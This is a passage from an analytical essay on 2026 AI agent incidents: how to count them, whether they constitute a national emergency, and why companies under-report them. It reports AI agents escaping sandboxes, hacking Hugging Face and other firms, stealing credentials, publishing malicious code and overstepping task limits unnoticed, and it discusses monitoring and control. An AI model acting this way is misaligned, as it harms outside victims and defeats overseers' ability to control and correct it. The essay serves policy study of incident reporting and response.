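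The search is more informative about how complete Anthropic's count is. It found the four known intrusions again and nothing else as serious, so four is probably close to the full number of serious intrusions in those records. Few counts of AI incidents have been checked this way, because it is so expensive. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) calls the search a forensic exercise that almost no other developer could carry out.

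Broader or tougher testing can raise a developer's incident count even as its models improve. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to act outside the limits it has been given. It also says Anthropic has broadened its testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Each addition gives Anthropic more chances to catch the model misbehaving. If the company published only the number of times a model misbehaved, a better model that faced tougher tests could look worse than the one it replaced, and the company would have a reason to test less.

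### Where databases built on news go wrong

Most of what the public knows about AI incidents outside the developers' own tests comes from journalists, who don't choose stories to build a representative sample. A robotaxi that drives into a flooded road makes good television, but a benefits system that wrongly rejects a few hundred applications may never make the news, particularly if the applicants don't know that software made the decision. Atherton's Kosovo search shows how much can be missing even when local reporters have covered the incidents.

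Databases also contain entries that arguably don't belong there. The OECD's monitor uses AI to identify news stories that describe incidents. It included a story about the bank Barclays cutting 5% of its workforce as AI made some of its work more efficient, classing the job losses as harm to a group of people. Experts at The Future Society's London session would have disagreed about that classification. If the monitor counts every such story, its total will rise whenever companies announce layoffs and mention AI, and readers who take "AI incident" to mean a malfunction will misunderstand the trend.

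Incident counts also depend on uncertain judgments about whether AI was involved. Many AIID headlines describe a video or voice as "purportedly" AI-generated, because the editors can't examine it and the victim may only be guessing how the fraud worked. Some of those scams probably involved an ordinary impersonator or conventional editing software. As people come to expect deepfakes, they may blame AI for more frauds that didn't involve it, which would raise the count. Convincing fakes lower it, because a victim who never suspects AI won't mention it to a reporter.

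Grouping many events into one entry or counting the same event twice also distorts the totals. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry in the monitor, but it covers all of the Observatory's 300-odd cases from July. If a newspaper also covered one of those cases by itself, the monitor could list it again separately. A reader who added the Observatory's figures to the OECD's would count some events twice.

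Several rising charts may not be independent evidence, because they can draw on the same data. The AI Incident Tracker, for example, takes its reports from the AIID and uses language models to sort them along five classification schemes. If the AIID's editors work through a backlog, both charts go up. The sorting adds uncertainty too, which is why MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study comparing eight language models with expert human reviewers. If the project switched to a model that rated incidents as more severe, the number of serious incidents would appear to rise.

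Incident databases very likely miss more cases than they wrongly include, and so understate the total number of harms. They could still overstate how fast harms are increasing. If a database caught 1% of incidents one year and 2% the next, it would miss nearly all of them in both years, but its count would double even if the actual number of incidents stayed the same.

### Data that would show a real rise

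The most useful single statistic would be the number of incidents per million agent tasks at a fixed level of severity. Dividing by tasks removes the effect of growing use, and fixing the severity keeps a rise in trivial incidents from looking like a rise in serious ones.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy organisation, already has a severity scale for loss of control. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the summer's incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2. Someone could count only events at Level 2 or above, using the same written criteria each quarter, and have a second person rate a sample of them to check whether the ratings are drifting.

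The chance of detecting an incident also has to stay constant, so a developer can't rely on users' posts or staff complaints. It could instead review a random sample of its agents' transcripts every month, treating them all the same way whether or not they had been flagged. When it improved its review method, it could run the old and new methods side by side for a month to see how much of any rise came from better detection. It would also need to report coding, web browsing and security testing separately, because a shift towards riskier work could raise the overall rate even if the rate didn't rise for any one type of work.

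Serious incidents are rare, so the samples would have to be large. Four incidents in a year are compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about one to about ten a year, even if the incidents were independent. Anthropic's four were not independent, because they all arose in tests built by the same outside partner with the same misconfiguration. To be reasonably confident of a 50% rise, an analyst would want about 40 incidents in one period and 60 in the next. At a hypothetical rate of ten incidents per million tasks, the analyst would have to review about four million tasks in each period. Anthropic's search shows that at least one developer can review records on that scale.

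Running a fixed set of tests on every new model would be cheaper. It would show whether models were becoming more or less likely to overstep their limits, without anyone needing to know how much people use them. But the tests would cover only the situations their designers thought of, and developers may end up training their models to do well on them.

A regulator would still want the raw count, because it shows how many incidents there are to investigate. If agents became half as likely to fail per task while people used them three times as much, the number of incidents would rise by half even though each task had become safer.

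## Whether the incidents amount to an emergency and call for a collective response

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the US Senate that "AI is a national emergency". Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that this changed no law, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Sanders asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intellectual abilities, but no vote followed. His bill has sat in the Senate Commerce Committee since September, and he plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

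The speech claims both that AI has created an emergency and that society has to organise a response instead of leaving each company to deal with its own failures. These claims need separate arguments. For comparison, Sanders said that the government would investigate a manufacturer whose toy killed or injured children, and that every state would shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick. Health inspectors routinely close such restaurants under ordinary law, without anyone declaring an emergency. A person can therefore want inspectors for AI and still think the word "emergency" is wrong.

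An emergency can also exist without requiring society to act. Hugging Face had an emergency by any reasonable standard when OpenAI's agents were inside its servers in July, and Hugging Face's own staff ended it.

### Four tests for an emergency

The National Emergencies Act doesn't define "emergency", so it is little help in deciding whether something is one. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Disruption to money, energy, communications or transport can count as damage to welfare. Ministers can make emergency regulations only if the emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, if the need is urgent, and if existing law may be too slow or too weak. Under the American Stafford Act of 1988, the president can send federal help when a disaster is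 more than a state and its local governments can handle.

Four tests follow from these laws:

- **Grave harm:** the event has done serious damage to people or to things they depend on, or threatens to.
- **Little time:** the damage would happen or grow while people followed ordinary procedures.
- **Overwhelmed institutions:** existing bodies and laws can't deal with the problem even when the people in charge try.
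- **Need for coordination:** the parties involved can't contain the problem by acting separately.

A need for coordination suggests an emergency only in combination with the other three signs, because routine activities such as air traffic control also need coordination.

The British wording is also useful because it rules out an easy argument from each side. It counts threatened damage, so a sceptic can't dismiss the emergency just because AI agents haven't killed anyone. It also requires the emergency to be at least "about to" happen, so the possibility of a catastrophe some day isn't enough. Most of the disagreement about AI is over what falls between deaths that have already happened and a catastrophe that might come some day.

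### The case for an emergency

According to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), Sanders first cited recent outages that had disrupted banking, air travel, email and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency, and said they might be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns". He was also concerned about jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. His greatest fear was that AI could "escape human control and threaten the very existence of humanity".

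Sanders said he was "not an expert" and was relying on people who are. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, reports that his prepared remarks cited, among others, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the company leaders Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, and more than 1,000 scientists. Sanders said their fears might be misplaced, but added, "I would rather be safe than sorry."

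That last remark is an argument from precaution, which requires only that a catastrophe be possible and irreversible, not that it be likely. On this reasoning, a pause is a small sacrifice if there is even a few per cent chance of losing everything. The argument's weakness is that it doesn't establish which precaution to take. A pause, a licensing agency and a better alarm system are all precautions, and someone still has to show how much each would reduce the danger.

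Talk of an emergency had spread through Congress three months earlier, after warnings from inside Anthropic. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that it started when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit the company after four months and given up his equity, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks, another employee, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years".

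Within days, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Solender (2026), in *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings*, reported a letter urging the Speaker of the House to cancel the coming recess because AI's risks needed "urgent action". The House had four working days left before the six-week recess.

Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic representative, wrote on September 10 that "our government is asleep and out of touch". His post said that Anthropic's lead safety researcher had just resigned and put the chance of extinction at 10%. He seems to have merged two people, since Coxon had resigned but it was Hubinger, still employed, who gave an estimate of more than 10%. Khanna made five demands:

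1. A federal agency for AI like those for nuclear power and aviation.
2. Certification of a model's containment before release, including kill switches and human permission before a system rewrites itself.
3. Liability for agents on the open internet, with compulsory insurance.
4. Criminal penalties for releasing an uncertified model.
5. Oversight hearings, and protection for whistleblowers.

These are all permanent institutions of the kind that governments set up for dangerous industries, not emergency powers, and Congress would need months to write them into law. Khanna's later plan for a temporary ban on recursive AI (systems that improve themselves) is closer to an emergency measure. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reports that he justified the ban by citing the risk to civilisation.

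The reasons that these people gave rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Reason | Who gave it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Outages in banking, air travel and email | Sanders | Recent events in which AI's role is unproven |
| Cyberattacks on critical services | Sanders | Recent attacks, many by people using AI as a tool |
| Loss of many millions of jobs | Sanders | A forecast |
| Privacy, democracy and children's well-being | Sanders | Effects of ordinary use, with or without a failure |
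| Loss of control and extinction | Sanders, Khanna, Coxon, Hubinger, Marks | Expert judgement about future systems |

Only the outages and cyberattacks are incidents in the usual sense, and the outages are weak evidence. According to Giella, the administration says the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks. Smaller attacks, including ones that used AI, could still have caused them, but so could a bad software update. Job losses may deserve a large political response, but a count of AI incidents doesn't show how many jobs will be lost.

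The employees' warnings are harder to weigh. They work with unreleased systems and know things that outsiders don't, and Coxon's decision to give up equity makes a selfish motive less likely. But developers who sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone are making a forecast, and outsiders can't check it the way they could check a log file. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

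80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, agrees in *'Warning shots' for AI* that the summer's incidents did no significant damage, "but we can't count on that being true in the future". It thinks that loss of control over powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. On this view, the incidents matter as evidence that agents will already override limits to finish a task, rather than for the harm they did.

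### The case against

The damage so far has been small. None of the eight cases set out earlier is known to have injured anyone, and Scientific American describes the disclosed damage at Hugging Face as limited. *On the Loose* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, adds that the agents never copied their weights, the numbers that make up a model, off OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could therefore have stopped them at any moment by switching off its own machines, if it had known what they were doing.

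The circumstances were unusual too, because OpenAI had turned off normal safeguards and set the agents a goal that rewarded breaking into things. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) calls this "Human failures all around". If that is right, the remedy is better practice at a few companies, and the public has little reason to fear the products it uses.

Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who used to work on AI and cybersecurity at Meta, accepts part of this. He told Scientific American that such tests are "totally normal" and that the industry has run them for years. But he thinks the models are now strong enough for a failed test to affect real systems, and he expects people to look back on the breach as an "inflection point". That makes the testing conditions less reassuring. Hugging Face was not taking part in a test, and the false murder tip came from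 a commercial model that was doing simple tasks on web pages and that nobody had asked to hack anything.

The Hugging Face breach was not a one-off, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "unprecedented", according to Harvard's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked user accounts on the site and looked for flaws in it as early as May. OpenAI's agents also attacked RubyGems, a software service, about two months before the main breach. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, counts six further incidents that OpenAI had identified by September. There were also cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google.

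Other sceptics say that the incidents are real but that people have misread them. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) argues that the kind of rogue AI people fear is a contradiction, because it would be intelligent enough to overpower humanity yet unable to notice that its orders had become absurd. The essay describes language models as "plot extenders" that continue whatever story they are given and can't judge whether it still makes sense. It attributes their apparent rebellion to a limit on how general their intelligence is.

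Some of Anthropic's evidence fits this account well. When Mythos 5 was about to publish its malicious package, it concluded that it was in a simulation, which allowed the story to continue. But the argument is less reassuring than its title suggests. An agent that can't tell when a task has become absurd is dangerous if it is also good at breaking into computers, however philosophers classify it. Archer and Suhendra themselves say that the risks remain.

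The journalist Eoin Higgins argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) that panicked commentators accepted an industry narrative about how powerful its agents are, when OpenAI had simply failed to restrict them. The warning is fair in general, since a company that sells AI has some interest in making it sound formidable, but it fits this case less well. Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI said anything. Poor restrictions explain how the agents got out, but the agents then took credentials and ran commands on another company's servers, which is hacking in the ordinary sense.

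#### Normal technology, revised

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative to the emergency view. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species. It argues that people can keep control of AI without "drastic policy interventions".

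In light of the summer's incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject that September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They concede that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models before release, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. They now call for urgent action because agents might soon make large-scale cyberattacks possible.

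They still reject the idea that a rogue agent is a catastrophe in itself. They want governments and companies to identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each one. For agents, they would put extra effort into control (limiting and monitoring a system) ahead of alignment (trying to make the system itself behave as intended). They say control methods that already existed would have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

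They stay calm because of what they call the continuity hypothesis. If dangerous abilities arrive gradually, each failure gives people a chance to correct course before the next, larger one. Agents began misbehaving in public view while they were "still far from causing serious harm" and bad at hiding what they did, and society reacted fiercely to fairly small harms.

This depends on someone noticing the small failures. Anthropic's January intrusion went unnoticed for at least six months, and the agent didn't need to hide because nobody was looking. During that time the warning existed only in a log, so nobody could learn from it. If the continuity hypothesis is true, it is therefore a reason to find and report incidents quickly, and it is a reason for calm only to the extent that people do so.

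#### Law made in a panic

The political objection to the word "emergency" is that panic produces bad law. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, call mass panic "the most hostile setting for sound public policy" and ask why Congress doesn't use the laws it has. They are particularly suspicious of proposals to let the biggest AI companies agree on a slower pace. Amodei had suggested this in an essay, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly setting up their own standards body. In any other industry, leading firms that agreed to slow down would look like a cartel. Wimbish and Dayen also suspect that the companies' heavy spending, more than safety, explains their new interest in slowing down.

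FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) raises the related concern that lawmakers who respond by prohibiting whole categories of experiments may produce a "legislative hangover" that holds back progress without making anyone safer. A ban on cybersecurity tests is easy to imagine after this summer's incidents, but it would have stopped the UK AI Security Institute from learning how Mythos 5 behaves.

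Those who want emergency action can reply that ordinary politics has produced very little. Sanders's bill never left committee. In *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, Mills (2026) describes how top Democrats were still demanding restrictions that Congress had not passed in November, after Axios reported on internal safety alarms at frontier companies. Alarm can move a legislature when nothing else will. But an alarmed legislature moves towards whatever proposal is ready, and a sweeping ban is much quicker to draft than a working reporting system.

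### The argument for a collective response

The case for organised action doesn't need a forecast of catastrophe. It has four steps, all of which concern events that have already happened:

1. When one developer learns from a failure, its rivals could benefit from the lesson too.
2. Similar failures have appeared at several organisations.
3. The people harmed are often outsiders who had no say in the risk.
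4. No single party can see all the warning signs.

If these are true, companies acting separately will share too little and protect outsiders too weakly, and some common arrangement could do better.

#### Lessons that benefit rivals

A safety lesson resembles what economists call a public good. One company can use it without leaving less for others, and once it is published, nobody can easily keep rivals from using it. The company that publishes it bears the whole burden but receives only a small part of the benefit.

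Suppose that publishing a report on an incident costs a developer $2 million in staff time, legal risk and embarrassment, and saves each of five rivals $1 million. The six companies as a group would gain $3 million, but the developer that published would lose $2 million, so it keeps quiet. If all six reason this way, each repeats mistakes that another has already made.

A real example of the benefit came in the summer, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records and find three intrusions it hadn't known about. But both companies published details that no law required them to, though the invented figures imply that they wouldn't. Reputation, pressure from staff and the chance that a victim will speak first all give a company reasons to be open. The public-good argument predicts too little sharing rather than none, and FAI notes that the present practice depends on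 good faith.

A better objection is that publishing a lesson achieves nothing if companies already know it but lack the will to apply it. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, many security professionals think the companies neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan agree only in part. They think known methods would have been enough in July, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved research problem. The public-good argument applies fully to that research and to any tools it produces. Getting a company to use precautions it already knows about takes something else, such as an enforced standard.

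#### Similar failures in several places

Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and a UK government institute got into outsiders' systems or tried to, so it is hard to blame one careless company. The causes varied, though. OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, and a better one would have helped. It would not have helped with Anthropic's agents, which used an internet connection that a partner had left open by mistake, or with the institute's, which had been given access on purpose.

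In each incident, supervision of the agents while they worked was slow or missing. Some of the incidents also involved the same model. By July 24, Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 had put malicious code on a public registry. On July 25, agents running on Mythos 5 began overstepping their limits in the UK institute's test. A same-day warning to everyone testing that model could have arrived before most of the damage, which is a more practical argument for shared reporting than a general appeal to learning.

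This step is weaker as an argument about AI in general, because most of the cases came from security testing at a few organisations. They don't show that hospitals or banks using AI agents have the same problem.

#### Outsiders who bear the harm

Hugging Face's staff, the open-source maintainer and the Philadelphia police had no say in how the tests were run. Economists call harm to outsiders like these an externality. A developer that doesn't pay for the damage has less reason to prevent it, so it will tend to take more risk than is best for society.

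Holding the developer liable is the standard remedy, and it needs no new agency. Wimbish and Dayen would presumably start there, given their preference for existing law, and Kapoor and Narayanan say policymakers should make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. But victims can't sue if they don't know what happened. When Anthropic contacted two of the companies its models had broken into, neither had noticed the intrusion. For harms like these, a duty to tell victims has to come before any duty to compensate them.

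#### Signals that no one party can see

Hugging Face and OpenAI each knew only part of what happened in the July breach until they compared notes. OpenAI called Hugging Face a week after the intruders had been cut off, so FAI overstates the delay when it says the truth came out weeks later in a conference talk. Even so, Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI and spent that week not knowing who its attacker was.

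This step also needs narrowing, because OpenAI held most of the evidence itself. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A national reporting centre would have added little if OpenAI's staff had stopped the agents in June. Pooling signals helps most when each party holds a fragment that looks trivial by itself. For example, PyPI knew of a malicious package and a scanning company knew of stolen credentials, but neither had a reason to suspect an AI developer's test.

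The four steps support a shared channel for warnings, a duty to notify victims and some enforced minimum of supervision for risky tests. They don't support a ban or a pause, which would also have to rest on the forecasts. They also don't settle who should run the arrangement. If the companies run it themselves, they could use a forum for safety warnings to agree on prices or release dates, which is Wimbish and Dayen's cartel problem. Having a public body run it, or a private one with a public regulator present, would reduce that danger.

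### Preparing without emergency powers

A middle view between declaring an emergency and trusting the usual channels is that governments should build a permanent capacity to respond and reserve emergency powers for an actual emergency. FAI cites the history of the Morris worm to support this view.

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it copy itself out of control. Within hours it had infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network, and many stopped working. Administrators at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analysed the program overnight and worked out a defence. Most of them did not know one another, and the response depended on a few people who happened to have each other's phone numbers.

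At a meeting five days later, officials and researchers concluded that somebody needed to be in charge next time. This led to the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, which began about five weeks after the worm with four part-time workers, some of whom had no security background. The government didn't have to suspend any law or ban any research to create it.

CERT also shows how slow this approach can be. Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke, whose history of incident response FAI cites, argue that the main difficulty was getting strangers to trust one another with embarrassing information, not solving technical problems. When the Melissa virus struck in 1999, much of the world still had no team to call, and the network did not mature until about 2005. FAI admits that nobody has that long this time. Anyone who accepts 80,000 Hours' estimate of one to ten years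 could fairly say that an AI equivalent of CERT might arrive after the disaster it was meant to handle.

The best answer to this is to start preparing now, and to practise. In April and June 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis under time pressure, about an AI system escaping control at a frontier developer. IST says the exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current models could do. A government that discovers this in an exercise can fix it without the pressure of a real crisis. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, likewise propose measures that policymakers can take now against a loss of control that has not yet happened.

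The weakness of standing bodies is that people stop funding them when nothing goes wrong. After the autumn's outages, lawmakers asked President Trump to reinstate the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had existed under President Biden to examine major failures. The board would have been the obvious body to investigate whether AI played any part in the outages.

FAI borrows the phrase "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complex technologies will produce accidents however well people manage them. Perrow thought society might have to redesign or abandon some of these technologies. FAI concludes more optimistically that accidents are worth having if people learn from them. That holds for accidents that do little harm, such as the Hugging Face breach and Morris's worm, which caused some lost work and a few bad nights. It doesn't hold for accidents with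 engineered viruses, so the middle view works only alongside tighter precautions wherever a first accident could be very large.

### How the incidents score

The 2026 agent incidents did not themselves cause **grave harm**. Whether they show a threat of it is harder to judge, because they show that agents can break into real companies but give little evidence of how soon one might break into a hospital or a power grid. Some other incidents in the public databases did more damage. When Grok's users were making thousands of sexualised images an hour, the harm was serious and every hour of delay added victims, but a single company could stop it by changing its product.

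Whether the incidents meet the **little time** criterion depends on who has to act. Hugging Face had only hours. The UK institute's staff also needed to act quickly, and they ended every run within an hour of their alert. The incidents alone don't require Congress to act that fast, because nothing in them would become irreversible during the months it takes to pass an ordinary law. Someone who expects human extinction within a few years will understandably disagree, but that disagreement is about the forecast.

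Institutions were unprepared rather than overwhelmed. Once somebody noticed an intrusion, ordinary measures ended it. Hugging Face cut off the agents, and PyPI removed the package. The failures came earlier, when nobody was watching or when staff saw a warning and thought it minor. Congress was not overwhelmed either. It had the power to act but chose to go on recess, and declaring an emergency would not necessarily change that choice.

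The **need for coordination** is clearly met, because developers, testers and victims held different parts of the same events.

The record fully meets one test and meets another only for the people closest to an incident. That isn't enough to call the situation a national emergency, but it does justify a shared system for reporting and response, because the case for such a system depends mainly on the need for coordination.

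The verdict could change quickly. If an agent copied itself onto computers that its developer didn't control, nobody could end the incident by shutting down one company's servers. Time would be short and ordinary procedures might well fail, even if the agent had not yet harmed anyone. Widespread attacks on essential services would pass the harm test, whether an agent launched them by itself or a criminal told it to. Curi describes attacks on critical infrastructure as already mounting by December, so investigators could most usefully check that part of Sanders's case first.

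## Why incidents go unreported and what gets people to report

An AI incident reaches a regulator or a public database only if someone notices it, realises it is worth reporting and decides to report it. Reporting can fail at any of these steps, for different reasons. Better monitoring software won't help if the company's lawyers then advise against sending the report, and a promise of legal protection is no use for a problem nobody has noticed.

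### Failures that nobody notices

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents that Microsoft recorded between June 2020 and February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, but only 13.7% of those in Microsoft's other cloud services.

One reason is that many of the monitors were adapted from tools that track measures such as response times and failed requests in older services. A chatbot that quickly returns a fluent but wrong answer does well on those measures, so users, rather than monitors, often spotted bad output. Nearly half of the AI services were also still in development or preview. Incidents that people reported often went to the wrong team first, which helps explain why AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to resolve as others.

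These figures cover one company and mostly concern reliability. Among the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, 85.5% involved poor performance or failed deployments, and 14.5% involved bad output. The figures also leave out failures that neither a person nor a monitor noticed, so the monitors probably missed more than 38.3% of all failures.

The remedy is to monitor what an AI system writes and does, as well as whether it is running. This takes time because somebody has to investigate the false alarms. The false alarm rate for Microsoft's AI services was already 11.0%, compared with 3.8% for its other services. The first scan in Anthropic's search of its own records flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which then had to be checked again.

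Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, because the company has to keep and read what they write. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data even after its owners had disguised or aggregated it. And some harms don't show up in a company's logs. If an AI system wrongly rejects a benefits claim, the log shows a completed task, and only the claimant knows the answer was wrong.

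### Staff who don't know that it counts

People who notice something odd may not act on it if they think it is routine. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at suspicious activity in a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI already had incident procedures at least seven months before the breach of Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes the company describing formal response plans, thresholds for escalating a problem and on-call rotations.

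Training that uses real cases helps more than another policy document. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists the lack of structured training among the barriers to reporting in India's telecoms industry. An engineer who has studied the OpenAI case will know to report an agent that messages other agents without permission. Near misses need the most attention, because AI has no widely used system for recording them and staff have few examples to learn from.

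Telling staff "if in doubt, report it" produces many trivial reports. A company can tolerate them because its safety team can sort them before deciding which ones to send on. A regulator that gave every company the same instruction would have to do that sorting itself.

### Lawyers and managers

Once staff have recognised an incident, the draft report goes to people whose job is to protect the company. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a candid report worries them because the facts needed to prevent the next incident would also help anyone suing or prosecuting the company. Those facts include what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short.

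Lawyers can often advise a company to stay silent about an incident without breaking the law. Merken and Scarcella found no broad US requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm (*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, September 2026). Companies that do report may write so vaguely that nobody can learn from the report. The usual remedy is to limit how courts and regulators can use reports, but this may deprive victims of evidence.

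Managers also fear for the company's reputation. Agarwal and Nene expect telecoms operators in competitive markets not to disclose AI failures unless they get legal protection or some other incentive. They recommend hiding the identity of whoever reports. That would keep a company that reports from looking worse than a rival that doesn't, but customers couldn't use the reports to avoid careless companies.

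A planned share sale gives a company a reason to hide incidents, because bad news can lower the price. Anthropic still disclosed its agents' visa applications and false murder tip on October 9, 2026, less than three weeks before it filed to sell shares to the public. Hiding the incidents would have been risky too, since investors who buy shares without knowing about a problem may sue when it comes out.

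### What companies tell their investors

Securities law could bring some AI incidents to light, because listed companies have to tell investors about some events that are important enough to affect a decision to buy or sell. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked how often AI incidents appear in those disclosures. They started with 1,389 entries in the AI Incident Database dated from 2019 to 2026 and kept the 307 that they could match to a US-listed company. These incidents involved 21 companies, and Alphabet and Meta accounted for more than half of them. For each incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed over the next 12 months.

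| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share of 307 |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

At most seven of the 307 incidents were identifiable. The line between the top two categories is uncertain because a second person classified all three legal cases differently. After a review, Chincholikar and Chawla would move one of the three into the top category, which would raise that category's count to five and leave the total at seven.

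The four incidents that companies specifically described were one from Zillow, one from Meta and two from General Motors. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it shut down a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving car company. Meta named a lawsuit in its filing. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 errors by generative AI, appeared in a filing as a specific event or a legal consequence.

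The study shows that securities filings are a poor place to learn about AI harm. An error that badly hurts a few people may cost a company as large as Alphabet almost nothing. And if companies rarely mention incidents in their filings that newspapers have already covered, they are unlikely to reveal many secret ones there. The study doesn't show that the companies hid anything or broke the law. The incidents were all public already, many may have been too small to matter to investors, and Chincholikar and Chawla didn't search press releases, earnings calls or company websites.

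*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) specify which AI incidents companies should disclose, such as systematic model failures, major outages and errors that require remedies for many customers. This would probably produce more reports, but it would also create extra legal work for companies. It would still miss harms that don't affect investors, as well as incidents at private companies. Chincholikar and Chawla had to drop 243 incidents because they involved private companies.

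### Reports that contain secrets

Some reasons for withholding details are good. A full account of an agent's escape may describe an unpatched security hole, quote a customer's private conversation or reveal how the company trains its models. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' files contained stolen credentials. A regulator that published such files, or lost them to hackers, could help the next attacker.

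A company can instead send a full report to a regulator through a secure channel, and the regulator can publish a shorter version without the sensitive parts. Agarwal and Nene recommend a similar combination of anonymisation, standard disclosure formats and controlled sharing. The regulator then has to pay for strong security, because a collection of unfixed flaws in leading AI systems would attract attackers.

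Companies can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing failures. A company might call its failure to read its own alerts a trade secret, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the claim was fair. It would be safer for the regulator to decide what to withhold, after hearing the company's reasons. Details of a security hole could be published once it is fixed, because there is then much less reason to keep them secret.

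### People who don't know where to report

Members of the public have less to lose from reporting, but they often don't know that AI was involved. The Australian urology patient knew because the clinic had asked for permission to use an AI scribe. A job applicant may get the same rejection letter whether a program or a person made the decision.

Those who do suspect AI may not know whom to tell. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes calls from The Future Society and other groups for a national US database, because no central one existed. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process, but Hoefer describes the process as a channel for AI developers. Public catalogues such as the AI Incident Database accept reports from anyone, though few patients or job applicants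 are likely to have heard of them.

Companies could tell people when they use AI and include a link for reporting problems. The form should ask what happened and what harm resulted, without requiring the person to know which model was responsible. Sidhu and colleagues note that little research exists on how to help people with limited technical knowledge make voluntary reports, so a regulator would have to test the form on ordinary users.

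Many of these reports would be about ordinary software, or about a decision that was correct but unwelcome. If a regulator received 100,000 reports a year and spent ten minutes on each, it would need about ten full-time staff just to read them. That seems affordable for a national government, and worthwhile because some harms are visible only to the people they affect.

### When silence is cheaper

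Suppose a company knows about an incident that no law requires it to report. If it cares only about money, it will report when:

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost if discovered

The cost of reporting an incident includes staff time, legal risk and lost business. Suppose that reporting would cost a company $2 million. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that outsiders will find out anyway, which would cost it $6 million. The expected cost of silence is 20% of $6 million, or $1.2 million. This is $800,000 less than the cost of reporting, so the company doesn't report the incident.

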